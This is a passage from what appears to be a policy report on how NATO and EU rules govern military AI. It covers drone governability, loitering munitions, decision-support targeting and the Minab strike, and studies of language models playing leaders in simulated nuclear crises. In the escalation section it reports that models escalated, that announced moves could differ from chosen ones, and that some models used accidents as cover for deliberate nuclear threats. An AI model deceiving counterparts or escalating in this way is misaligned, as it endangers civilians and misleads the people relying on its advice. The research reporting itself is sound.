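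Most of the standards work on trustworthy AI deals with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The European Defence Agency says that defence also needs standards for other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Civilian standards are also little help to an army that has only a few images of a new enemy vehicle or has to approve an update overnight. Some of the ethical advice fits defence even less well. The agency recommends designing AI systems so that people of any age or ability can use them, which suits a tax website better than a fighter aircraft's targeting display.

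The white paper criticises the roughly 80 lists of ethical attributes that organisations including NATO and the EU have produced. It argues that the lists are abstract, lack guidance for developers on how to build systems, and do not help when two values conflict. It prefers value-based engineering, in which a team describes a particular system, asks the people it affects which values are at stake, and turns the answers into technical requirements. A certified "value lead" oversees the work, and advocates can speak for people who cannot take part, such as civilians in a war zone.

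The criticism of the lists is fair, but it also applies to the agency's own paper, which lists 45 properties, including governability in NATO's exact words. Value-based engineering would produce more specific requirements, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a civilian's advocate against an officer who needs the system next month.

### The follow-up, and the plan for autonomous systems

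The white paper ends with 14 recommendations, including a European database of defence AI risks, a military version of the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI, and a standard way to evaluate general-purpose models for tasks such as mission planning. The agency intended the recommendations to inform a second version of its AI action plan, but it does not appear to have published that version.

The European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announces a study of generative AI for defence and describes field trials near Rome of autonomous systems for military logistics. Experts from 22 countries took part, and the trials produced a guide for ministries buying such systems. In May 2026, ministers endorsed the first phase of a plan to strengthen the agency, due to start in the middle of the year (European Defence Agency, 2026). The plan includes a permanent structure for joint procurement.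 If the agency helped several countries buy the same drone, it could write its advice into the contract, which would bind the supplier.

*The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024), from the European Defence Agency, is mainly a plan for building these systems faster. It runs in three phases from 2024 to 2038. Its three main goals are swarms for surveillance, swarms for logistics, and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems that carry out attacks together. The last of its three strands of work, on nearly fully autonomous systems, excludes "lethal autonomous weapons".

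How much this excludes depends on the definition, and under Germany's narrow one it would exclude almost nothing. The EU priorities that guide the plan include armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

According to the plan, testers cannot cover every situation a highly autonomous system might face, and traditional methods seem inadequate for systems that keep learning. To help address this, it proposes a shared European platform where countries could test systems against the same scenarios and measures. Governments would first need to approve a business case for the platform. The rule for standards is to use civilian ones as far as possible and military ones when necessary.

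### Governability in a surveillance drone

An imagined example shows how much guidance these texts give an engineer. An army orders an unarmed drone to watch a border for twelve hours at a time. AI software plans its route, and its operator sits 200 kilometres away. The army wants to apply the principle of governability to the danger that the software might fly the drone across the border and provoke the neighbouring country.

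NATO's principle of governability requires that it be possible to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025), which accompanies the white paper, repeats this and suggests seven metrics. They cover the origin of data, data quality, compliance with ethics guidelines, reliability, security incidents, response time after an incident, and surveys of the people concerned. None has a threshold, and several measure how an organisation works rather than what a machine does. An army could therefore score well on record-keeping and staff surveys even if its drone did not respond to the operator's commands. For the related property of controllability, the annex only refers engineers to two ISO documents.

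The engineers therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as unintended behaviour. They choose flying too close to the border, because it is too late once the drone has crossed it. They also have to decide what "deactivation" means. Switching off the whole drone would make it crash, perhaps into a village, so they decide to disconnect only the AI route planner and let a simple autopilot fly the drone back.

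They can calculate the minimum safe distance. At 50 metres per second, the drone travels 150 metres in the three seconds a monitor needs to react. The radius of a turn banked at 30 degrees is 50² / (9.81 × tan 30°), or about 440 metres. A tailwind of 15 metres per second would push the drone roughly 270 metres further, and its estimate of its own position might be wrong by 100 metres. The total is 960 metres, so they set the limit at one kilometre.

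The result is a testable requirement: "If the drone comes within one kilometre of the border, an independent monitor shall disconnect the AI route planner within three seconds, and the drone shall turn back without crossing, with or without a radio link." The white paper supports this design by recommending monitors and backup systems, but the engineers choose the distance, the time and the fallback.

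The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often a system has the chance to fail. Even the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a rate below one in 1,000 may not be enough. A drone that approaches a border ten times per flight could still cross it about once every 100 flights. An army making 20 such flights a day might then have a crossing about every five days. Neither NATO nor the European Defence Agency offers a method for choosing an acceptable rate.

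The trials must also include deliberate interference. If an enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals, the monitor may show the drone as inside its area after it has left. The agency wants runtime checks to account for such attacks but does not prescribe a test.

NATO's "appropriate human-machine interaction" raises questions that the European Defence Agency's human factors requirements only partly answer. The requirements establish that the screen must show the operator when the autopilot has taken over, but not whether the operator may reconnect the route planner or whether one operator may supervise five drones. The agency's *AI Use Cases for Defence*, another annex, marks controllability as a risk in one tactical scenario, but that marking does not indicate how large the risk is.

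Another team could use the same texts to design a drone with no automatic monitor, whose operator has to notice the border and press a button. That team could also claim to have followed the governability principle. If the two drones patrolled the same border for two allied armies, a commander used to one might badly misjudge the other.

### Whether NATO and the EU are drifting apart

| | NATO's own systems | Allies' national systems | European Defence Agency guidance |
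|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | NATO's commands and agencies | Governments, through a political promise | Nobody |
| When it applies | The whole life of a system, with an assessment before deployment | The whole life of a system | The whole life of a system, with most detail on design and testing |
| Who checks | Project leaders, with guidance from the board | Each government | Each government that chooses to use it |
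| What follows a breach | No published penalty | Criticism from allies at most | Nothing |

The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a think tank, argues that the main danger for Europe is "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO's and the EU's defence AI. NATO's priority is that allied forces can work together, while the EU puts more emphasis on its own industry and control over critical technology. If they develop separate data systems, tests and rules without coordinating, their forces' systems may not work together in a crisis. The foundation accepts different approaches but proposes that both build responsibility into systems from the design stage, as a common baseline. It expects decisions in the next two to three years to determine whether the two converge or diverge.

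The principles show little sign of such a split. The agency copied NATO's definition of governability, listed NATO's principles among the frameworks it recommends, and invited NATO to its 2025 conference on autonomous systems. The white paper also identifies a lack of interoperability as a hazard that could prevent coalition operations. Neither system imposes detailed duties on national armies, so a government that belongs to both organisations does not face contradictory orders.

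The argument is stronger for testing and infrastructure. NATO is building on DIANA's test centres, and the European Defence Agency is building on its own network of more than 300 military test centres. If their methods differ, a manufacturer may have to test the same drone twice, and an army may not trust results from the other network. Different choices of cloud services and data formats could divide forces even more, because they are expensive to change later.

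ICDS instead sees the main divide as between American and European policy inside NATO. Without addressing the foundation's argument directly, it concludes that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without American help, and that this requires some decoupling. On this view, close coordination through NATO could leave Europe dependent on American suppliers whose government no longer shares Europe's priorities.

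The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the foundation also treats dependence on American cloud services, computing power and software as a major concern. Europe could develop its own models and data centres and still use NATO's formats for exchanging data, so that a French system could pass a target's location to an American one. But the receiving army could not judge the French system's reliability from a common format, and neither NATO's principles nor the agency's guidance currently obliges allies to share test results.

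## How far the rules cover autonomy in targeting

European armies have begun to buy weapons, including loitering munitions, with software that can find targets, and NATO has bought software that recommends targets. When lawmakers wrote rules for autonomous weapons, they had in mind something close to loitering munitions, not targeting software, which US forces used in thousands of strikes in 2026.

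### What European forces have bought

In February 2026 Germany bought two types of loitering munition, the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from STARK, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026). Virtus can stay in the air for up to 75 minutes and fly up to 130 kilometres, and it is already in use in Ukraine (ntv, *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen*, 2026). At roughly 100 kilometres an hour, it would take an hour to reach a target area 100 kilometres away, and a column of trucks can drive a long way in that time. Human control therefore depends heavily on what the operator can see and do at the end of the flight.

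Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that Virtus passed its live-warhead trials in August and the HX-2 passed in mid-November. A photograph in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) shows a Virtus flying low towards an old Leopard 1 tank. A third munition, Rheinmetall's FV-014, will go through the process later.

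The German parliament allows the ministry to buy munitions in series only after they pass the whole qualification, so the firm orders so far cover only those needed for the tests. STARK nevertheless cites a first batch worth €275 million and a framework worth €2.9 billion. Parliament approved €270 million in February, and Großwald's *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade* (2026) notes that the larger sum does not appear in the Bundestag's record. The first deliveries are to go to the German brigade in Lithuania.

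Denmark is also introducing Virtus. Soldiers from its intelligence regiment in Varde were the first in the Danish forces to complete operator training, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

When Helsing presented the HX-2 in December 2024, it promised that a human operator would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions, and that the munition could search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data connection. These promises are compatible if the operator picks a target first and the software only follows it after the link fails. They are much harder to reconcile if the munition is still searching at that point, because nobody can then confirm or stop its choice. "In or on the loop" also leaves open whether the operator has to approve each attack, and the German defence ministry's concept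 doesn't require this approval.

NATO's main purchase is a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System. NATO's communications agency bought it in March 2025 for the alliance's operational headquarters, about six months after NATO had defined what it needed. The Dutch forces also use Palantir software.

### One munition, two sources of money

A hypothetical munition shows how much the source of funding matters. It flies for an hour, its software recognises military vehicles, and its operator confirms each target by radio. If the enemy jams the link, one setting lets the munition choose a vehicle by itself within an area the operator has drawn on a map. A consortium develops one version with a European Defence Fund (EDF) grant, while a start-up develops an identical one with private capital and sells it to one defence ministry.

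The EDF version probably falls outside the funding ban in Article 10(6), because it is designed to strike vehicles and an operator can control it. The ethics review is more demanding, because the consortium has to justify each automated function. The independent experts might ask why the munition needs to choose vehicles without a link to its operator, and the Commission could make the grant conditional on removing that setting. The start-up has to answer such questions only if its customer asks them.

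The main advantage of the EDF route is that people who neither make nor buy the weapon examine its design while it is still cheap to change.

Once a ministry wants to buy the munition, mostly the same rules apply whoever paid for its development. Each state that adopts it must carry out its own weapons review, so Denmark has to review Virtus even if Germany has already approved it.

National checks depend on the buyer. Germany requires a conformity check and an approval for use, and its parliament can attach conditions to the money, as it did for the HX-2 and Virtus. A munition that fails to meet these conditions does not get a series order. But a hit on a hard target with a live warhead mainly shows that the munition reaches its aim point and explodes. To find out how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, testers need many runs against tractors. A state without a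 similar parliamentary condition could buy either version with less scrutiny.

| Stage | Developed with an EDF grant | Developed privately, bought with national money |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Funding ban and ethics review | Whatever the customer demands |
| Development | The Commission can check the promises in the grant agreement | No EU check |
| Purchase | The buyer's tests and any conditions from its parliament | The same |
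| Legal review | Every state that adopts the munition | The same |
| Use | Humanitarian law, national orders and, for allies, NATO's principles | The same |
| Later software updates | Each state decides whether to repeat its review | The same |

The start-up's version therefore avoids two checks, both on the design. No EU rule specifies who may switch on the setting for jammed links in either version, although that choice probably affects civilians more than anything in the grant agreement. A commander takes a small risk by switching it on over a minefield where only the enemy drives, but switching it on over a road that refugees use might be unlawful.

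National procurement also matters because of its size. The €270 million that the Bundestag approved for Virtus, a single type of munition, equals about a fifth of the EDF's average annual budget. If STARK's framework is real and Germany uses all of it, Germany will spend the equivalent of more than two years of EDF funding without any EU ethics review.

The national route can still have an advantage. A start-up whose munitions are already in use in Ukraine may learn about jamming and camouflage years before an EDF consortium finishes its prototype. It could use that experience to make the software better at distinguishing targets or more independent of its operator, and only the customer can influence which it chooses.

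### When a person only approves

Maven proposes strikes but does not carry them out. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack and with which munitions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in the American version, language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them.

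Such a system falls outside both the EDF's funding ban and the UN talks on autonomous weapons because a person formally makes the decision. The EDF's ethics review would cover it only if it were part of a project that applied for EDF money, and NATO bought its version ready-made.

Under its own AI strategy, NATO should have assessed Maven's risks before deploying it. A legal review is less certain, because Protocol I requires one only of the members that have joined it. NATO as an organisation, the United States and Turkey have not joined, and some members that have may not review software that only recommends targets.

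Whether human approval gives real control over a strike depends largely on how much time reviewers have. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days. On the first day, a single team would have had about 86 seconds per target. Twenty teams working at once would have had nearly half an hour, and analysts had presumably studied many of the targets months earlier. No European rule sets a minimum time or number of staff for the review, so an army could cut it from half an hour to a minute and still truthfully say that a human approves every strike.

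Speed also has advantages. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general who credits AI with getting warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. But Brennan thinks analysts must know when to question the AI's recommendations.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on advice from a machine. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested for it in two experiments with 558 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random.

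When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. They were right about 70% of the time at first, but only about 50% after hearing the robot's worthless advice, which is no better than chance. However, the task was deliberately confusing, and participants could rely only on memory. An officer who can call up a second image and has time to look at it is in a better position.

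Germany's ministry and the European Defence Agency both rely on training, the usual remedy for automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) suggest in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that a little training may not be enough. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

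A medical trial supports the same conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups to diagnose six cases. One group received correct advice from a language model on every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

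None of these experiments took place in a real headquarters, where lawyers and several layers of staff may look at the same target, so they don't show how often officers there approve bad recommendations. But they make it hard to accept a trained human's presence as sufficient evidence of control. A ministry could measure the problem in its own forces by mixing false recommendations into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to security staff's X-ray screens.

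### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other reports give slightly different totals. US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved, but as of late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

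Few dispute that the data was outdated. The school stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show a wall around the school from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. According to Middle East Eye, which cites The New York Times, officers at US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database (The Decoder).

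Accounts of AI's role differ. O'Connor summarises press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people instead. They say the base was a fixed target on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. They think software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake, but they do not know whether anybody asked for such a comparison.

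The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that the school in Iran was one of them. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the target. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

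The accounts may be closer than they look. People could have left the wrong entry in the database, and Maven could then have carried it into a strike plan before anyone checked it. Old imagery also does not fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it dates from about 2019, when the wall and the entrances had already been there for some time. Either somebody misread the image or nobody used it to question an older classification.

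It remains unknown whether Maven ranked or displayed the site, how long the reviewers had, and which warnings they ignored. The military may not have records that would answer these questions. According to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Central Command "did not know" whether AI had been involved in US strikes in Iraq in 2024, although a senior official had boasted of using it to identify targets.

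In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, in Minab and Lamerd. It did not need to resolve the question of AI to reach this conclusion. The strikes killed at least 178 civilians (The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The investigators concluded that US forces had acted recklessly (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). But the mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

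### Is existing law enough?

The Minab attack is good evidence for the view that existing law would suffice if armies applied it. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful, citing the old duty to take all feasible precautions. Someone should have checked whether the building was still part of the base, and it makes no legal difference whether the entry came from a clerk or an algorithm. A special rule for AI might have helped the defence, if lawyers could argue that the software was not "autonomous" or had not itself chosen the target.

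The law's weak point is the word "feasible". A reviewer with 90 seconds can feasibly check very little, so faster software could lower the standard of care without anyone deciding to. The best reply is that the duty also binds the people who plan the operation, so a commander who chooses to attack 1,000 targets in a day, when the staff can properly check only 300, should not be able to plead a lack of time. That reading seems right, but a court would need to know how the staff worked that day, and nothing in Protocol I requires an army to record it.

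Humanitarian law also applies to each attack separately, and it doesn't limit how many targets a headquarters can approve. If 2% of approved targets are wrong, a headquarters that approves 50 a day makes one mistake a day. If software lets it approve 1,000 a day with the same accuracy, it makes 20, even though each decision is as careful as before. The software would have to cut the error rate to 0.1% to keep mistakes at one a day, although faster targeting might save lives in other ways by shortening the war.

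Critics of the current rules think the rules concentrate on the wrong systems. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor in a comment about decision-support software that the short time for reviewing intelligence makes it increasingly difficult to ensure meaningful human control over what forces strike. A munition that waits two minutes for an operator to look at one vehicle may leave more room for human judgement than a headquarters that approves a target every minute, yet most of the regulation applies to the munition.

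This criticism is largely right about the binding rules written specifically for AI, but less so about the other texts. Germany's concept covers decision support, as do NATO's principles and the voluntary texts from the REAIM summits. Extending a ban to decision-support software would be difficult, because a definition that included Maven might also include a digital map showing enemy positions. It would be more practical to regulate how armies use the software: how old the data may be, how long a reviewer must have, and what the system must record.

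Ministries could start with their purchase contracts. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for features that prevent it, so they don't get them. A buyer could require a warning whenever the latest image of a target is more than a year old, and a log of what the officer looked at before approving the strike. The Dutch defence ministry is still waiting for its European replacement for Palantir, so it has time to require both features.

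## How far the rules cover escalation

Most rules on military AI concern one side's weapons or attacks, but escalation depends on how the other side interprets and responds to them. An army could therefore check every target carefully and still start a larger war than it intended.

### Four ways AI could escalate a conflict

Opposing automated systems can react to each other faster than commanders can follow. Suppose two navies send uncrewed boats to patrol a disputed strait. Each boat's software responds to a radar lock with jamming, to jamming with a warning shot, and to a warning shot with direct fire. If each response takes two seconds, the boats go from a radar lock to direct fire in six seconds, before an officer ashore has understood the first alert.

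Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated selling helped cause a sudden plunge in US share prices. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Two hostile navies have no shared authority that could impose a pause on both of them.

Decision-support software can escalate a crisis even when its facts are right. After a neighbour shoots down a drone, a minister's staff might ask a language model for options and get five, of which four are military. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the minister may pick one without asking why the list contained so little diplomacy. The software can also shorten deliberation. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade after almost a week of discussion. If software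 had produced a detailed strike plan on the first morning, it might have been harder for him to wait.

False warnings are an older danger. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Better software should make fewer such mistakes, but even a good system produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are very rare. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000, only about 1% of its alarms are real. In a severe crisis, when the chance might be one in 1,000, about half are real. Officers would then have good reason to believe an alarm, even though it would have about an even chance of being false.

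The other side can also misread an accident. If a software fault sends a drone across a border, the neighbouring state may think the incursion was deliberate because it cannot see the fault.

AI in nuclear command could be dangerous even if it never controls a launch. Nuclear command systems carry warnings to leaders and orders back to the forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" these systems and lead to hasty launch decisions. For example, an enemy might tamper with a few sensors to make a country's leader think its missile submarines were about to be lost, and the leader might feel pressure to use them before they were lost.

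### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied decision support by having language models play national leaders or advise them. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date, and ran each simulation ten times. All five models showed sudden escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

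The behaviour was fairly easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the game with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each variation. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. Since fewer than 50 added words made the model much more cautious, a similarly short instruction might also make a model more aggressive.

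*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported much more alarming figures. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced their intended action, then chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

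GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that testers need to vary the time pressure, because a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action and the game's accident rule turned it into all-out nuclear war. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents, which happened 46 times, could only make an action more severe. It also points out that the game rewarded aggression, and that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

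These objections considerably weaken the headline figures. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, so a model trying to win had reason to escalate and little reason to make concessions. The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss because the same rules applied with and without them, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. The 11% figure is only partly reassuring, because a single nuclear strike can be a catastrophe.

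Models have escalated much less in other tests. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), an earlier study by Payne, models facing international crises could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

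The advice was also unstable. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of them. For 24% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

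Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. The model almost never recommended nuclear use when it answered single questions, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games with a deadline. A test's design strongly affects how dangerous a model appears.

The language of the question can affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models the same nine rounds of a growing crisis and asked only for the tenth decision. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. European armies work in more than 20 languages, so two allied headquarters could get different advice from the same model about the same crisis.

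Comparisons between models and people are rare. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that American students had received in four crisis exercises. Depending on the model, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, although the models mostly justified theirs in terms of cooperation and stability. Severity increased most for Mistral 3, whose maker works with the French armed forces ministry, though this does not mean that French officers use this model for such decisions.

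### What the games show about armed forces

These experiments show that a model's advice can depend on things that should not matter much, such as chance or the language of the question. That is a good reason not to base a serious decision on a single answer.

These studies do not show how likely an army with AI is to start a war. A real government has advisers who disagree, allies to consult and intelligence it can check. Its leaders also know that they and their families could die. In most of the games, no person could reject the model's choice. Students are also poor substitutes for a cabinet, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Newer models may behave differently, and so may the same model once a ministry adds its own instructions and documents.

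A ministry that wants to know how its own system behaves will therefore have to test it. The ministry could ask the system the same question 20 times, in each language its staff use, with and without a deadline, and count how often the advice changes. The European Defence Agency has recommended a standard way to evaluate general-purpose models for mission planning, and a test like this could be part of it.

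### What existing rules contribute

Humanitarian law governs the conduct of attacks but not their effect on the stability of a crisis. A strike on a remote radar station may harm no civilians and be lawful, even if the enemy takes it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The proportionality rule does not cover the risk of a wider war, and a weapons review would not normally reject a weapon just because it alarms a neighbouring state.

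Humanitarian law also mostly applies once an armed conflict has begun, whereas much of the danger comes earlier. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), an English version of the ethics committee's opinion, likewise applies humanitarian law to military AI in armed conflict, alongside the French constitution and national law.

Before a war, the main legal limit on escalation is the United Nations Charter, which forbids states from using or threatening force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. But a government that acts on a false alarm may sincerely believe it is defending itself. Putting missile crews on alert usually breaks no rule.

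The ban on EDF money for certain autonomous weapons explicitly allows funding for early warning systems. This is sensible, since better sensors could prevent a repeat of the 1983 false alarm. But the exception neither limits false alarms nor requires a second, independent sensor to confirm a warning. The fund's ethics review comes closer to addressing escalation because it includes a question about autonomous self-protection, but none of its specific AI questions covers how another country might interpret a weapon's behaviour.

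NATO's principle of governability helps with malfunctions but is less useful when systems work as intended. In a disputed strait, for example, each navy's boats could follow their instructions perfectly and still escalate a confrontation before anyone had time to switch them off.

Some national rules would help limit escalation in practice, even those written mainly with civilians or command in mind. Under Germany's mission limits, for example, a commander could forbid a boat to fire outside its own waters, which would make it less likely to start a war. If France follows its ethics committee's advice, commanders could reduce a system's automation when a crisis begins. Both safeguards work best if commanders use them before the first incident.

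Governments have acknowledged the wider problem at the United Nations. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, as adopted in committee that November, lists miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and escalation among the dangers, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### France and human control of nuclear weapons

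France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. In a 2022 working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind.

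The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the final order to the warnings and assessments that come before it. But AI could still do some of that work, such as filtering the satellite data, as long as people controlled whatever France considers critical. No outside body checks what France counts as critical.

The French president makes the final decision on using nuclear weapons. JIIA's *"Forward Deterrence" and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that Emmanuel Macron, in a speech on deterrence, based this authority on the president's direct election. The speech made clear who is responsible, but a president with a few minutes to decide still depends on information from the warning system.

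France nevertheless voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution in which the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Of the other eight nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

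The vote means that EU members could not present a common position. Austria and Malta were among the resolution's sponsors, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). The vote does not show that France has given up human control. The resolution also describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for a country that relies on deterrence.

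### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental war. They became common during the Cold War, when governments began to announce large military exercises in advance. In a 2025 paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, Romansky proposes adapting these measures to military AI. The EU partly funded the paper, but the paper does not represent EU policy.

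One proposal is for states to share information about how their systems behave. Romansky puts more weight on this than on verifying capabilities, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily see what a drone's software will do, and an update may change it overnight. A navy could, for instance, tell its neighbour that its uncrewed boats never fire without a human order. The neighbour could not inspect the software, but it could watch whether the boats' behaviour matched the statement.

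Crisis hotlines are another example. If a drone strays across a border, its owner could use an incident channel to explain that the software failed and that it has grounded the other drones of the same type. But an attacker could say the same. In Payne's games, models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents, for example by using one as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Evidence such as the drone's flight log or a visible halt to other flights would make an explanation more convincing.

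Romansky also recommends an international oversight body. It could arrange independent audits, develop standards for explaining and testing AI systems, and check armies' claims about them. It would probably have no power to punish anyone. Romansky expects a body that collects and shares expertise to come first, perhaps with help from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

When Romansky wrote in May 2025, governments had mainly adopted the easiest measure, talks. Two expert groups were also at work, one that the Dutch foreign ministry had helped to set up alongside the REAIM summits and another that UNIDIR runs with Microsoft. Neither has the powers of an oversight body. The December 2025 resolution on nuclear command added another forum for discussion, though most nuclear-armed states opposed it.

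None of these steps gives a European headquarters a direct line to Moscow for AI incidents. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which Russia and every EU member belong, created a model for one years ago when it agreed on national contact points for cyber incidents. Governments could extend the contact points' role to military AI without a new treaty, but Russia would have to agree because the organisation decides by consensus.

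## How far the rules cover loss of control

The remedy in most texts that address loss of control over military AI is that a person must be able to switch the system off. This works only if someone notices the problem in time and the army can manage without the system.

### Three ways to lose control

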